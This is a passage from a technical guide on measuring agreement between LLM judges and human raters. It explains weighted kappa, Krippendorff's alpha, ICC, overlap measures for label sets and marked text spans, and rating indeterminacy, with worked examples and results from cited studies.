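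For quadratic kappa, the squared gap is 1 on every answer. Pairing each of the person's four scores with each of the judge's four gives 16 pairs with an average squared gap of 3.5, so kappa is 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. The average unsquared gap over the same pairs is 1.5, so linear kappa is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33. (Dividing by the largest possible gap makes no difference here, since it cancels out.)

*Interval alpha* also uses squared gaps, but its chance pairs come from all eight scores pooled. These pairs have an average squared gap of 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71. It matches quadratic kappa partly because the sample is so small. With 400 answers in the same pattern, kappa would stay at 0.71 and alpha would fall to 0.67. As with pass-or-fail scores, kappa penalizes a strict judge less than alpha does.

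*Ordinal alpha* replaces each grade with its average rank among all the scores, then squares the gaps between ranks. In the example, the grades 1 to 5 become 1, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 and 8. This avoids assuming that grades are equally spaced, but the penalty for a disagreement now depends on how often raters use each grade. If 45% of all scores are 4s and another 45% are 5s, a 4 against a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than a 1 against a 3.

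The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) splits the variation in scores into differences between answers, steady differences between raters, and a remainder. In the example, the variance between answers is 1.67 and the variance between the two raters is 0.5. The remainder is zero because the judge scores every answer exactly one point lower than the other rater does.

absolute agreement = answers / (answers + raters + remainder) = 1.67/2.17 = 0.77

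consistency = answers / (answers + remainder) = 1.67/1.67 = 1

Ranking chatbots with a single judge requires only consistency, but applying a fixed pass mark requires absolute agreement. *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) notes that quadratic kappa can be interpreted as an ICC. It is closely related to the absolute-agreement form of the ICC, and with 400 answers in the same pattern, both coefficients would be 0.71.

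An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of several. If a project averaged the person's and the judge's scores, the absolute-agreement ICC of that average would be 0.87. If a paper reports "ICC = 0.87" without naming the form, the individual raters may be quite mediocre.

Consistency can even improve while error grows. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, fine-tuned a small judge to rate the factual accuracy of news summaries. Its consistency ICC with human scores rose from 0.19 to 0.32, and its mean squared error rose from 2.9 to 3.5. The gain in consistency was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. Still, a reader who saw only the ICC would think the judge's scores had moved closer to the human ones.

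### Three judges and three linguists

M-GATE, from August 2026, shows how these measures behave on real scores. In its task, a model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and raters compare the two English versions. Three small LLM judges and three professional linguists scored the same 300 pairs. The linguists worked independently, without seeing the judges' scores.

| | Exact | Within one point | Ordinal alpha |
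|---|---|---|---|
| Three judges | 59% | 92% | 0.82 |
| Three linguists | 51% | 79% | 0.69 |

The judges have a modest lead over the linguists in exact agreement and a larger one in avoiding serious disagreements. Two linguists were at least two points apart in 21% of comparisons, compared with 8% for two judges. Reporting only exact agreement would have left out most of this difference.

The sampling helps the judges somewhat. Burkert and colleagues drew equal numbers of pairs from four bands of the judges' average score, because most translations in normal use score near the top. A pair falls in the lowest band only if the three judges average below 2, which leaves them little room to disagree. The spread of scores also raises alpha. Burkert and colleagues call the balanced sample a more stringent test than normal use, but on the full benchmark the judges' alpha was lower, at 0.77, while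 their within-one agreement was higher, at 95%.

Narrowing the range of scores sharply lowers alpha. Among pairs whose average judge score was at least 3 but below 4, the judges were within one point of each other 85% of the time, yet their alpha was −0.26. The negative value comes from selecting pairs by their average score and does not show that the judges did worse than chance. When the average of three scores has to stay in a narrow band, a high score from one judge requires a lower one from another. Burkert and colleagues rightly warn against using these within-band alphas to assess the raters.

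Agreement between a single judge and a single linguist was lower than agreement among the judges. Across the nine judge-linguist pairings, alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 and within-one agreement from 72% to 82%. The judges also scored 0.21 points lower than the linguists on average. Burkert and colleagues argue that this does not affect the ranking of models, since the same judges score them all. But it could affect comparisons between languages, because the judges were 0.29 points stricter than the linguists for widely used languages such as German and Japanese, and no stricter for languages with little training data, such as Tigrinya. The judges' scores may therefore understate how far models lag in the second group.

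### The choice of scale

Changing the scale can also change a project's agreement figures. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks. Every rater scored every item on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so the study tests the effect of the numerical range rather than the number of available grades. The table gives the absolute-agreement ICC between the students' average score and the models' average score, for all 150 items and for three of the benchmarks.

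| Scale | All items | MT-Bench (chatbot answers) | STS-B (sentence similarity) | SummEval (summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 | 0.905 | 0.582 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 | 0.878 | 0.463 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 | 0.928 | 0.567 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but 0–10 was best for MT-Bench and 0–100 for STS-B. With only 25 items per benchmark, some of these differences could easily be chance. The study better supports the weaker conclusion that agreement figures from different scales are not directly comparable. Even the same model did not always score consistently across the three scales. The ICC between a model's scores averaged 0.949 on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and benign statements, but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. Most of the six models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent.

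The study also shows that a low ICC need not mean large errors. On the 0–5 scale, the people's and models' averages differed by 8.5% of the range on MT-Bench and 13% on ToxiGen, yet the ICC was much lower on MT-Bench (0.517) than on ToxiGen (0.862). An ICC compares the gaps between raters with the differences between items, so even small gaps can produce a low ICC if the items all deserve similar scores.

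Warrens cites earlier work showing that quadratic kappa also tends to rise as a scale gets more categories. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two judges graded the seriousness of model errors on nine levels. Over 60,568 records, kappa was 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic weights. The paper partly attributes these low values to the lower chance agreement on a nine-level scale. The trend Warrens cites counts against this explanation, and lower chance agreement raises kappa if observed agreement stays the same. The paper's other explanation, that the two judges treated long and hedged answers differently, is more convincing.

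### Raters who crowd the middle

A common worry is that quadratic weights overstate agreement for cautious raters. A rater that avoids the ends of the scale will seldom be far from the others, and quadratic weights penalize small gaps very little.

If a judge gives every answer a 3 and a person uses each grade from 1 to 5 equally often, their quadratic agreement without correction for chance is 87.5%, which is far too high. Weighted kappa is 0, because the judge's scores would match the person's equally well in any order. The objection therefore holds against uncorrected measures, such as the quadratic weighted agreement in *Exposía* (2026), a study of academic writing and feedback. That paper uses an uncorrected measure because kappa and alpha can mislead when most scores are alike. That concern is justified. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators of legal summaries gave nearly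 everything a 4 or 5 on several criteria, and weighted kappa became unstable on those criteria. As with rare failures, the remedy is a sample with more varied quality.

Warrens found that agreement on the middle grade can have no effect on quadratic kappa. He built three tables for a three-grade scale that differ only in how often both raters chose the middle grade (0, 21 or 71 times). Exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84%, and linear kappa from 0.34 to 0.48 to 0.54, but quadratic kappa stays at 0.50. This happens on any scale with an odd number of grades if one rater uses the lowest and highest grades equally often, the second-lowest and second-highest equally often, and so on. Warrens considers this a defect and recommends linear weights for anyone who wants a single figure.

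The worry is more serious for a judge that only compresses the scale. Suppose a person scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. Unweighted kappa is 0.50, linear kappa is 0.71 and quadratic kappa is 0.86. This judge never identifies a terrible or outstanding answer, even though its quadratic kappa looks excellent.

Real models behave much like this. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, asked several models to score 597 clock drawings from a screening test for cognitive impairment. The scale ran from 0, for something unrecognizable as a clock, to 5, for an accurate one, with about 100 drawings at each score. The models gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. GPT-5 still did this when given 30 example drawings that covered the whole scale. A full table of counts would show this compression.

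### When one point decides the outcome

Partial credit is a mistake if a one-point gap can change the decision based on the score. If an answer needs a 4 to pass, two raters who give it a 3 and a 4 disagree completely about whether it passes, while two who give it a 4 and a 5 agree. The simplest solution is to convert the scores to pass or fail and calculate ordinary agreement and kappa on those.

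With a pass mark of 4, the person passes two of the four answers and the judge that is one point too strict passes one of those two, which gives 75% agreement and a kappa of 0.50. Linear kappa is a reasonable choice if nobody has set a pass mark yet, because it is a weighted average of the pass-or-fail kappas at every possible mark, as Warrens explains. Here those kappas are 0, 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for marks of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and their weighted average is the linear kappa of 0.33.

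Two models can come within one point of the human score about equally often and still differ widely at a pass mark. In the clock-drawing study, GPT-5 was within one point on 92% of the drawings and GPT-5.4 on 89%. A score of 3 or below indicates impairment in this study. Of the drawings that humans scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 scored 81% above 3 and GPT-5.4 only 45%, so GPT-5.4 would have wrongly flagged more than half of them as showing impairment. It also caught more of the drawings that humans scored 3 or below, 97% against 88% for GPT-5.

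Sometimes a cut-off matters less than it appears to. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, used a judge to grade harmful explanations as mild, moderate, severe or extreme, and then retrained the model that wrote them. The judge matched human grades exactly in 68.6% of cases and within one level in 92.2%. Its most common error was to grade as "severe" what people graded as "moderate", so those cases counted three times in the retraining instead of twice. To test whether such errors mattered, they altered 20% of the grades and trained again. The retrained model's accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, and 5 to 12 more harmful explanations remained.

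## Credit for label sets that partly overlap

Partial credit on an ordered scale depends on how far apart two scores are, but label sets have no built-in distance, so an agreement measure has to define one. Suppose a rubric lists five possible faults (unsupported claim, missing caveat, wrong tone, outdated, too long) and three people mark every fault they find in one answer. Ana marks "unsupported claim" and "missing caveat", Ben marks only "unsupported claim", and Chloe marks "unsupported claim" and "wrong tone". All three found the unsupported claim, but no two chose the same set of labels.

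### Five measures of overlap

| Measure | Credit for two label sets | Ana and Ben | Ana and Chloe | Ben and Chloe | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the sets are identical, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jaccard | Shared labels divided by all labels that either rater marked | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.44 |
| Dice | Twice the shared labels divided by the two set sizes added together | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.61 |
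| MASI | Jaccard times 1 (identical sets), 2/3 (one contains the other), 1/3 (each has a label of its own) or 0 (nothing shared) | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/3 | 0.26 |
| Hamming, 5 labels in the inventory | Share of the inventory on which both raters made the same decision | 4/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 0.73 |
| Hamming, 20 labels in the inventory | The same | 19/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 | 0.93 |

Dice equals 2*J*/(1 + *J*), where *J* is the Jaccard value, so the two measures always rank pairs of sets in the same order, but Dice gives more credit for a partial match. For two raters, Dice also equals the F1 score, which developers use to compare a model's labels with a reference.

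Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed MASI for annotating meaning, where a simple scheme can oversimplify the material. Two raters who mark {a, b} and {a} have a Jaccard score of 1/2, and so do two who mark {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}. MASI multiplies Jaccard by 2/3 when one rater's set contains the other's, and by 1/3 when the sets overlap but each has a label the other lacks, so the first pair scores 1/3 and the second 1/6. The distinction is sensible, but the two factors are conventions and can produce odd results. Two raters who each mark four faults and share three of them score 0.20, only slightly more than the 0.17 for a rater who marks four faults and another who marks just one of those four.

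Unlike the other measures, Hamming counts a label that raters all leave unmarked as agreement. When the inventory grows from five labels to twenty, the three people leave all fifteen new labels unmarked, so their score rises from 0.73 to 0.93 even though their marks haven't changed. Menzner and Leidner make the same point with the drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. People may disagree about which it shows, but they'll all agree that it doesn't show a horse, and each animal added to the list raises their agreement.

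If neither rater marks a fault, Jaccard, Dice and MASI all give 0/0, and the natural convention is to count this as full agreement. Most answers from a good chatbot will fall into this category, so the average will mostly reflect answers that both raters passed. If one rater marks nothing and the other marks a single minor fault, the same three measures give 0, the same score as when two raters mark entirely different faults. With five labels, Hamming similarity gives 0.80 in this case because the raters agree on the other four.

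All of these cases occur in *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026), which uses car adverts collected from a British sales site. Annotators read a phrase from an advert and picked every matching feature from a list of about 16 in the manufacturer's catalogue. In 118 comparisons between two people, the sets were identical only 52.5% of the time, but the mean Dice was 0.69. Neither person picked anything in 20% of the comparisons. In 22%, the two sets had nothing in common, and in nearly all of those only one person had picked any features.

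Exact match also gets harder as the sets grow. Ventirozos and colleagues had an LLM, Gemini 3.6 Flash, do the same task. It reproduced the human set exactly in 82% of cases where the person had picked nothing, 74% where the person had picked one feature, 34% for two or three and 14% for four or more. An audit found that the people were at fault in most of the disagreements over large sets, often because they had added features that the phrase only implied. Even so, exact-match figures from two projects are hard to compare if raters in one typically mark more labels.

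### Label sets in Krippendorff's alpha

None of these averages corrects for chance, and raters who mark many faults will share some by luck. Krippendorff's alpha can correct for this. It lets the user choose how to measure the difference between two values, so each label set can be treated as a single value, with one minus the Jaccard similarity as the distance between two sets.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label two more answers, and all three mark only "wrong tone" on the second and only "missing caveat" on the third. On the first answer, the three pairs of raters have Jaccard distances of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The six pairs on the other two answers have a distance of 0, so the average over all nine is 0.185.

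For expected disagreement, take the nine label sets and pair each with every other, ignoring which answer it came from. The 36 pairs have an average distance of 0.713, so alpha is 1 − 0.185/0.713 = 0.74. Other distances give other results:

| Distance | Alpha for the nine label sets |
|---|---|
| One minus exact match | 0.60 |
| One minus MASI | 0.67 |
| One minus Hamming, with 5 or 20 labels | 0.72 |
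| One minus Jaccard | 0.74 |
| One minus Dice | 0.81 |

Alpha for these labels is below Krippendorff's cut-off of 0.667 for tentative conclusions when the distance is exact match, but above his stricter cut-off of 0.8 when the distance is Dice. A paper that reports "alpha" for label sets without naming the distance therefore omits a choice that can determine whether the labels count as reliable.

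The number of available labels no longer matters for Hamming distance. Adding fifteen labels that nobody uses reduces observed and expected disagreement by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

Krippendorff and Craggs later developed a separate version of alpha for label sets in *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (2016). Drake's R package, *Krippendorff's Alpha for Multi-Valued Data* (2026), calculates it and also accepts sets of ordered or numerical values. The package stores a missing rating differently from an empty set. Any software for this purpose should do the same, because an empty set means that Ben saw the answer and found no faults, not that he never saw it.

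### An average over labels

Hamming distance, unlike Jaccard, Dice and MASI, is a sum over labels, so the overall coefficient can be split into one coefficient per label. Menzner and Leidner derive that, under the pooled chance model of Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa, the overall coefficient is exactly the weighted average of the per-label coefficients. The weight of a label with prevalence *p* is 2*p*(1 − *p*), the disagreement expected on it by chance. Hamming alpha differs only by a small-sample correction, which is the same for every label and so does not change the weights.

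In the example with three answers, the raters gave "unsupported claim" three times out of nine, always on the first answer, so that label has an alpha of 1 and a weight of 0.44. They gave "missing caveat" and "wrong tone" four times each, and each of these labels has an alpha of 0.60 and a weight of 0.49. The weighted average is 0.72, as in the table.

These weights cause trouble when the rarest faults are the most serious. Suppose "too long" applies to half of a chatbot's answers and "dangerous advice" to 1%. The weights are 0.5 and 0.02, so length counts 25 times as much as danger. If the coefficient is 0.80 for "too long" and 0 for "dangerous advice", the overall figure is 0.77. A reader who saw only that figure would not know that the raters agree on dangerous advice no better than chance.

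A plain average of the per-label coefficients weights every label equally, so rare labels add a lot of noise. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), a study of how research papers report on their human annotators, uses this kind of average. Its own annotators matched exactly on 79.2% of decisions, with an average alpha of 0.585. Several categories had high percentage agreement but low alpha, and alpha could even be negative for rare categories. With either form of averaging, it is still necessary to look at each label separately.

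Because Hamming scores each label separately, it also can't show that two raters use "missing caveat" and "unsupported claim" for the same fault. A table that counts which labels one rater gives when the other gives "missing caveat" would make this obvious.

### Labels that nobody uses

Menzner and Leidner show the effect of the label inventory in a tiny real sample. Three people read four sentences from news articles and marked types of bias from a list of 31. They marked a label in 28 of the 372 yes-or-no decisions and never used 20 of the labels.

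Their Hamming agreement was 0.914, which greatly overstates how often they chose the same labels. On the second sentence, one person marked political bias and projection bias, while the other two both marked unsubstantiated claims and word choice instead. Agreement on that sentence was still 0.89, because all three had left most of the list blank.

The chance-corrected result depends almost entirely on the model of chance:

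| Inventory | Observed agreement | Pooled label shares | AC1 | Fixed 0.5 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 labels | 0.914 | 0.232 | 0.903 | 0.828 |
| The 11 labels that someone used | 0.758 | 0.232 | 0.646 | 0.515 |

Deleting the unused labels leaves the pooled coefficient at 0.232, because a label with a prevalence of 0 has a weight of 0. AC1 weights each label by *p*² + (1 − *p*)² instead, so an unused label gets a weight of 1 and an evenly split label gets 0.5. All three people agree on an unused label because none of them applied it, so each unused label pulls AC1 towards 1. The fixed baseline gives every label the same weight, so the 20 unused labels make up almost two-thirds of the total weight.

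A researcher could therefore raise AC1 by adding unneeded labels to the inventory or lower it by removing some. Menzner and Leidner don't think either inventory is automatically right, but they advise against removing labels after seeing the results, since this changes what the coefficient measures. The full list is appropriate if the raters actually considered all 31 types.

They also calculate how low agreement could have gone, given how often the raters used each label. An unused label can't produce disagreement, and a label used once can produce it on only one sentence. In this sample, observed agreement could not have been lower than 0.849. AC1 therefore had to lie between 0.83 and 1, and the fixed-baseline coefficient between 0.70 and 1, while the pooled coefficient could have fallen to −0.34. An AC1 of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds, because the lowest possible value was 0.83.

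Four sentences are far too few for any conclusion about the raters, as the paper acknowledges. It reports an average MASI of 0.509, but the definition in the first table gives 0.33 for the same label sets, so the software may use a different version of MASI.

A simulation by the same researchers gives a broader picture. They generated label sets for 3, 5 or 10 raters, 20 to 100 items and 5 to 25 labels, and averaged 540 results for each scenario. In one scenario, raters ignored the item and marked each label at random with a fixed probability:

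| Probability of marking a label | Pooled label shares | AC1 | Fixed 0.5 baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 50% | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 |

When labels are rare or very common, AC1 and the fixed baseline are well above zero for random marking, as they were for random pass-or-fail scores. Menzner and Leidner conclude that zero means something different under each model.

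Even so, most readers will take zero to mean "no better than random marking", and only the pooled model matches that reading at every prevalence, so it seems the better default for label sets. Its drawback is that the coefficient can be lower for rarer labels even when raters are equally careful. In another scenario, each rater copied a hidden correct label set but got each decision wrong with probability 10%. The pooled coefficient was 0.63 for labels that applied half the time and 0.52 for labels that applied 20% of the time. The fixed-baseline coefficient stayed at 0.64, which is useful for a developer who wants to know how often raters make mistakes.

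### Divided votes and simulated chance

Two other designs are based on the idea that a rater who gives several labels may be unsure which is right, or that a project needs only one final label.

*Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability* (Rosenberg and Binkowski, 2004) uses 380 emails from a student computing society. Annotators sorted them into ten types, such as "question", "answer" and "social chat", and could add a secondary label to the primary one. The paper's augmented kappa splits an annotator's vote between the two labels, giving the primary label a weight between 0.5 and 1 and the secondary label the remainder. Agreement on an email is calculated by multiplying the two annotators' weights for each label and adding up the products.

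If both annotators give the same two labels equal weight, they score 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, although their label sets are identical. In the opening example, Ana and Chloe would score 0.25. Augmented kappa is therefore a poor choice when an answer can really have two faults.

Rosenberg and Binkowski wanted a diagnostic tool and said they did not mean to raise kappa. Average kappa was slightly lower with equally weighted labels (0.281) than with the secondary label ignored (0.299). They varied the secondary label's weight and sorted the emails into four groups by how each email's score responded. Annotators agreed on a single label for 92 emails and disagreed at any weight for 183. For 58, agreement was better when only the primary label counted, which suggests that annotators used the secondary label inconsistently. For 47, agreement was better with equal weights, usually because two annotators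 had chosen the same labels in opposite order. Such a list could help someone revise a rubric.

*Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations* (Marchal, Scholman and colleagues, 2022) addresses how chance agreement rises as annotators give more labels. Many projects eventually keep only one label per item, so two annotators count as agreeing if their sets share at least one label. With five equally common labels, two annotators who each pick one at random will agree 20% of the time. If they each pick two different labels at random, they will share at least one 70% of the time.

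They estimate expected agreement by simulating chance. For each item, a program draws the size of each annotator's label set from the sizes that occurred in the data, then fills the set with random labels drawn from that annotator's own label frequencies. The expected agreement is the average agreement between these random sets over many repetitions. This method is called a "bootstrap", but it serves a different purpose from a bootstrap interval.

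They tried it on 884 items from a study of how one sentence relates to the next, such as by giving a reason or a contrast. Two experts could give each item one or two of 19 labels. One expert gave two labels to 11% of items and the other to 66%, although both had the same instructions.

| Measure | What counts as agreement | Observed | Expected | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft match | At least one shared label, with chance calculated after discarding the extra labels | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
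| Bootstrapped match | At least one shared label, with simulated chance | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bootstrapped F1 | Dice overlap, with simulated chance | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Augmented kappa | Divided votes | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The gap between 0.68 and 0.50 reflects how often the experts differed on whether a second reading applied, even though they had at least one reading in common on 79% of the items. Marchal and colleagues recommend the bootstrapped match for judging a single final label and the bootstrapped F1 for seeing how annotators use additional labels. They also point out that when any shared label counts as a match, an annotator who ticks every label will always agree with everyone. The simulation only partly corrects for this.

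The simulation method resembles alpha with a Dice distance, but it draws labels separately for each annotator. Alpha redraws whole label sets from a common pool, which preserves the combinations that raters used. Like Cohen's kappa, the simulation therefore penalizes two annotators less than alpha does for having different labeling habits.

Researchers disagree about whether to count it as agreement when neither rater applies a label. Marchal and colleagues object to doing so in schemes with 40 or more categories, because annotators probably consider only the few that seem plausible. Menzner and Leidner reply that ignoring these cases treats a label that both raters rejected as if it had never been available.

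Which side is right depends on the form that raters fill in. If the form has a yes-or-no question for each of ten faults, raters decide on every one, whereas raters using a search box with 40 labels may leave some out without considering them. This matters when people pick faults from a long menu but an LLM judge has to return "true" or "false" for every label, because the judge's "false" is then more informative than a label a person didn't pick. It would be better to give both the same form.

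### Labels in a hierarchy

Many inventories have levels. "Factual error" might include "wrong date" and "invented source", and "wrong tone" might include "condescending". If one rater marks "wrong date" and another marks "invented source", all the measures above give them no more credit for agreement than if the second rater had marked "condescending".

A simple remedy is to add each label's parent to the set before comparing sets. With the parents added, the Jaccard similarity between {factual error, wrong date} and {factual error, invented source} is 1/3, while that between {factual error, wrong date} and {wrong tone, condescending} is 0. If one rater marks only the general label "factual error" and another specifies "wrong date", the similarity is 1/2.

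The same trick works badly with Hamming distance, because a rater who marks "wrong date" when the other marks nothing now disagrees on two labels, although only one judgment differs. Labels that exclude each other cause similar double counting. If one rater marks "too brief", there are two mismatches when the other marks "too verbose" but only one when the other marks nothing. Menzner and Leidner acknowledge that their method is often insufficient for such label sets. They recommend alpha with a distance designed for the task, or a statistical model of how annotators choose labels.

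Separate agreement figures for each level of label are easier to interpret than any combined distance. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) asked annotators whether a text was evaluative and, if so, whether it expressed emotion ("affect"), an opinion of someone's behaviour ("judgement") or an opinion of a thing ("appreciation"). Alpha among human annotators was 0.38 for evaluativeness, between 0.20 and 0.25 for appreciation and at most 0.19 for judgement.

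Disagreement about whether a passage is evaluative usually lowers agreement on the subclass too, since raters have to agree that a passage is evaluative before they can agree on what kind of evaluation it contains. To separate the two problems, a researcher can also calculate agreement on the subclass using only passages that both raters called evaluative. If that figure is high, the definition of "evaluative" needs work, whereas a low figure points to a problem with the subclasses.

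### Marked passages of text

Raters sometimes mark the words at fault instead of labeling the whole answer. Suppose one rater marks characters 10 to 30 as an unsupported claim, and another marks characters 20 to 40. The two spans share 10 characters and together cover 30, so Jaccard is 1/3, Dice is 1/2, and exact match is 0.

Kappa is awkward here because it requires the number of cases in which both raters said no. As *Annotation of Emotion Carriers in Personal Narratives* (2020) points out, nobody can say how many possible passages two raters jointly declined to mark. One way around this is to treat each character as a separate yes-or-no decision. For the two passages above, the results then depend on the length of the answer:

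| Length of answer | Agreement per character | Cohen's kappa per character | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 80% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 400 characters | 95% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 4,000 characters | 99.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The percentage rises for no good reason. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a corpus with marked personal information, has the same problem: its agreement figures are higher per character than per passage because all the unmarked text counts as agreement. Kappa, by contrast, approaches the Dice value as the answer gets longer. This supports the common practice of reporting Dice, usually called F1, when raters mark short passages in long texts.

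F1 for passages comes in several versions. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes one that gives credit only for exactly matching boundaries. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) uses versions that give partial credit for the share of each marked passage that the other annotator also marked. Its "hard" F1 also requires the categories to match, while its "soft" F1 ignores them. A large gap between the two means that annotators mark the same passages but assign them different categories.

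Answers in which neither rater marks a fault do not affect F1, so Kasner and colleagues report a separate score for answers that at least one rater left unmarked. The score is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of passages the other rater marked. It is 1 if the other rater also marked nothing and 0.5 if they marked one passage.

*Gamma* also corrects for chance. It pairs the two raters' passages to minimize the total difference in position and category, then compares that difference with the one expected by chance. *Seshat* (2020), a tool for labeling audio recordings, gives the formula for the difference in position. The formula adds the gap between the two starts to the gap between the two ends, divides the sum by the combined length of the passages, and squares the result. For the example, this is ((10 + 10)/(20 + 20))² = 0.25. Two passages that narrowly miss each other still have a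 fairly small difference, whereas F1 gives them no credit. However, gamma is undefined if one rater marks no passages.

To estimate chance agreement, *Seshat* cuts an annotation at a random point and swaps the two parts. *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation* (2024) calls the choice of method an open problem. Some raters mark one long passage where others mark two short ones, and some include the surrounding words, so it isn't clear what a random rater would do. The University of Pennsylvania's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* page offers another solution, a family of alphas for passages.

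Raters may also divide a whole conversation into segments, for example by topic. James recommends measures that compare boundaries, such as *boundary edit distance*, which counts the boundary additions, removals and shifts needed to turn one rater's division into the other's. He adds that these measures, like F1 and gamma, have no standard scale for interpretation because their values depend heavily on the task and on the tolerance for partial matches.

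F1 values vary widely. On 84 short texts generated from data, DeepSeek-R1 reached an F1 of 0.25 against error marks made by Kasner and colleagues. In the car adverts, three people reached 0.85 with one another. Car features are much easier to spot than subtle errors, and DeepSeek-R1 is an old model. The three people were also correcting passages that an LLM had already marked, so some of their agreement may be agreement with the LLM's draft.

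### Choosing a measure

Most of the choice can be made before anyone labels an answer, in this order:

1. Fix the inventory, and decide whether raters must consider every label. If the list differs between items, as it did for the car adverts, record which labels were on offer each time.
2. Decide what joint omission means. If raters answer yes or no for every label, use Hamming. If they pick from a long list, use Jaccard, or MASI if it matters whether one rater merely marked less than the other. If the project will keep only one label per answer, use the bootstrapped match.
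3. Name the chance model together with the distance, for example "Krippendorff's alpha with Jaccard distance". Pooled label shares are the safest default. Anyone who prefers AC1 or a fixed baseline should also give the lowest value it could have taken.
4. Report prevalence, observed agreement and the coefficient for each label. For a serious but rare fault, add the number of answers that both raters marked and the number that only one did.

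## Outputs that deserve more than one rating

A rater can have good reason to give two answers to a single yes-or-no question. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a birthday message to Dave, and it suggests "Another year older, you miserable old git". The message is affectionate if Dave is an old friend, but an insult if he is the user's new manager. The user doesn't say who Dave is, so a careful rater might find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but most rating forms accept only one answer.

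*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *rating indeterminacy* for cases where more than one rating of an output is reasonable. This can happen because context is missing or because a criterion is vague. For example, "rude or disrespectful" doesn't specify how rude a message has to be. Two raters may then consider the same two answers reasonable and disagree only because each picked a different one.

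### Forced choice and response sets

A form that accepts only one answer uses *forced choice*. A form can instead let raters tick every option they find reasonable, which gives a *response set*. A rater who ticks both "toxic" and "not toxic" in a response set means that either could be true, whereas in the label sets of the last section, a rater who marks an answer "outdated" and "too long" means that both are true.

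Suppose 50% of raters would tick only "toxic", 20% only "not toxic" and 30% both. If the raters who would tick both split evenly when they have to choose one, forced choice gives 65% for "toxic" and 35% for "not toxic". The table compares these raters with a second group in which nobody would tick both.

| | Some raters undecided | No raters undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Tick only "toxic" | 50% | 65% |
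| Tick only "not toxic" | 20% | 35% |
| Tick both | 30% | 0% |
| Choose "toxic" when forced | 65% | 65% |
| Choose "not toxic" when forced | 35% | 35% |
| Find "toxic" reasonable | 80% | 65% |
| Find "not toxic" reasonable | 50% | 35% |

The forced choices are identical, so they can't show which group did the rating, even with more raters. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning that the instructions never leave a rater with two acceptable answers. Adding a clearly defined "could be either" option would fully specify the task, and the first group's ratings would then be 50%, 20% and 30%. A rule such as "if in doubt, choose 'toxic'" would also fully specify it, and would give 80% and 20%. With the rule, the developer can't see how many raters were in doubt, but may need only the 80% figure.

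Better instructions can also save money. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, developers chose equally good judges whether they collected one rating per item on a fully specified task or three per item on an underspecified one.

### Comparing whole distributions

Most comparisons between a judge and several people first reduce the human ratings to one pooled label, such as the majority vote. A *distributional measure* keeps the split. It compares the share of people who chose each option with the share of the judge's repeated runs that did. Three such measures are common, and all of them are 0 when the two distributions are identical:

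- *Total variation* adds up the absolute differences between the shares and halves the sum.
- *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* is the sum of *p* × log(*p*/*q*) over the options, where *p* is the human share and *q* the judge's share. It measures how much more surprising the human answers are to someone who expected the judge's distribution.
- *Jensen-Shannon divergence* averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the midpoint between them. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 to 1.

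Suppose 65% of people choose "toxic". One judge always chooses "toxic", and another chooses it in 45% of its runs.

| Measure | Always "toxic" | "Toxic" in 45% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer matches the human majority | Yes | No |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence, people as reference | Infinite | 0.12 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The first judge agrees with the majority vote and the second does not, but the second is closer to the people on all three distributional measures. KL divergence is infinite for the first judge because it never gives the answer that 35% of people gave. Using the judge as the reference, rather than the people, gives 0.62, so a paper that reports KL divergence has to state the direction. Adding a small constant to every count keeps the divergence finite, but the result then depends on the constant.

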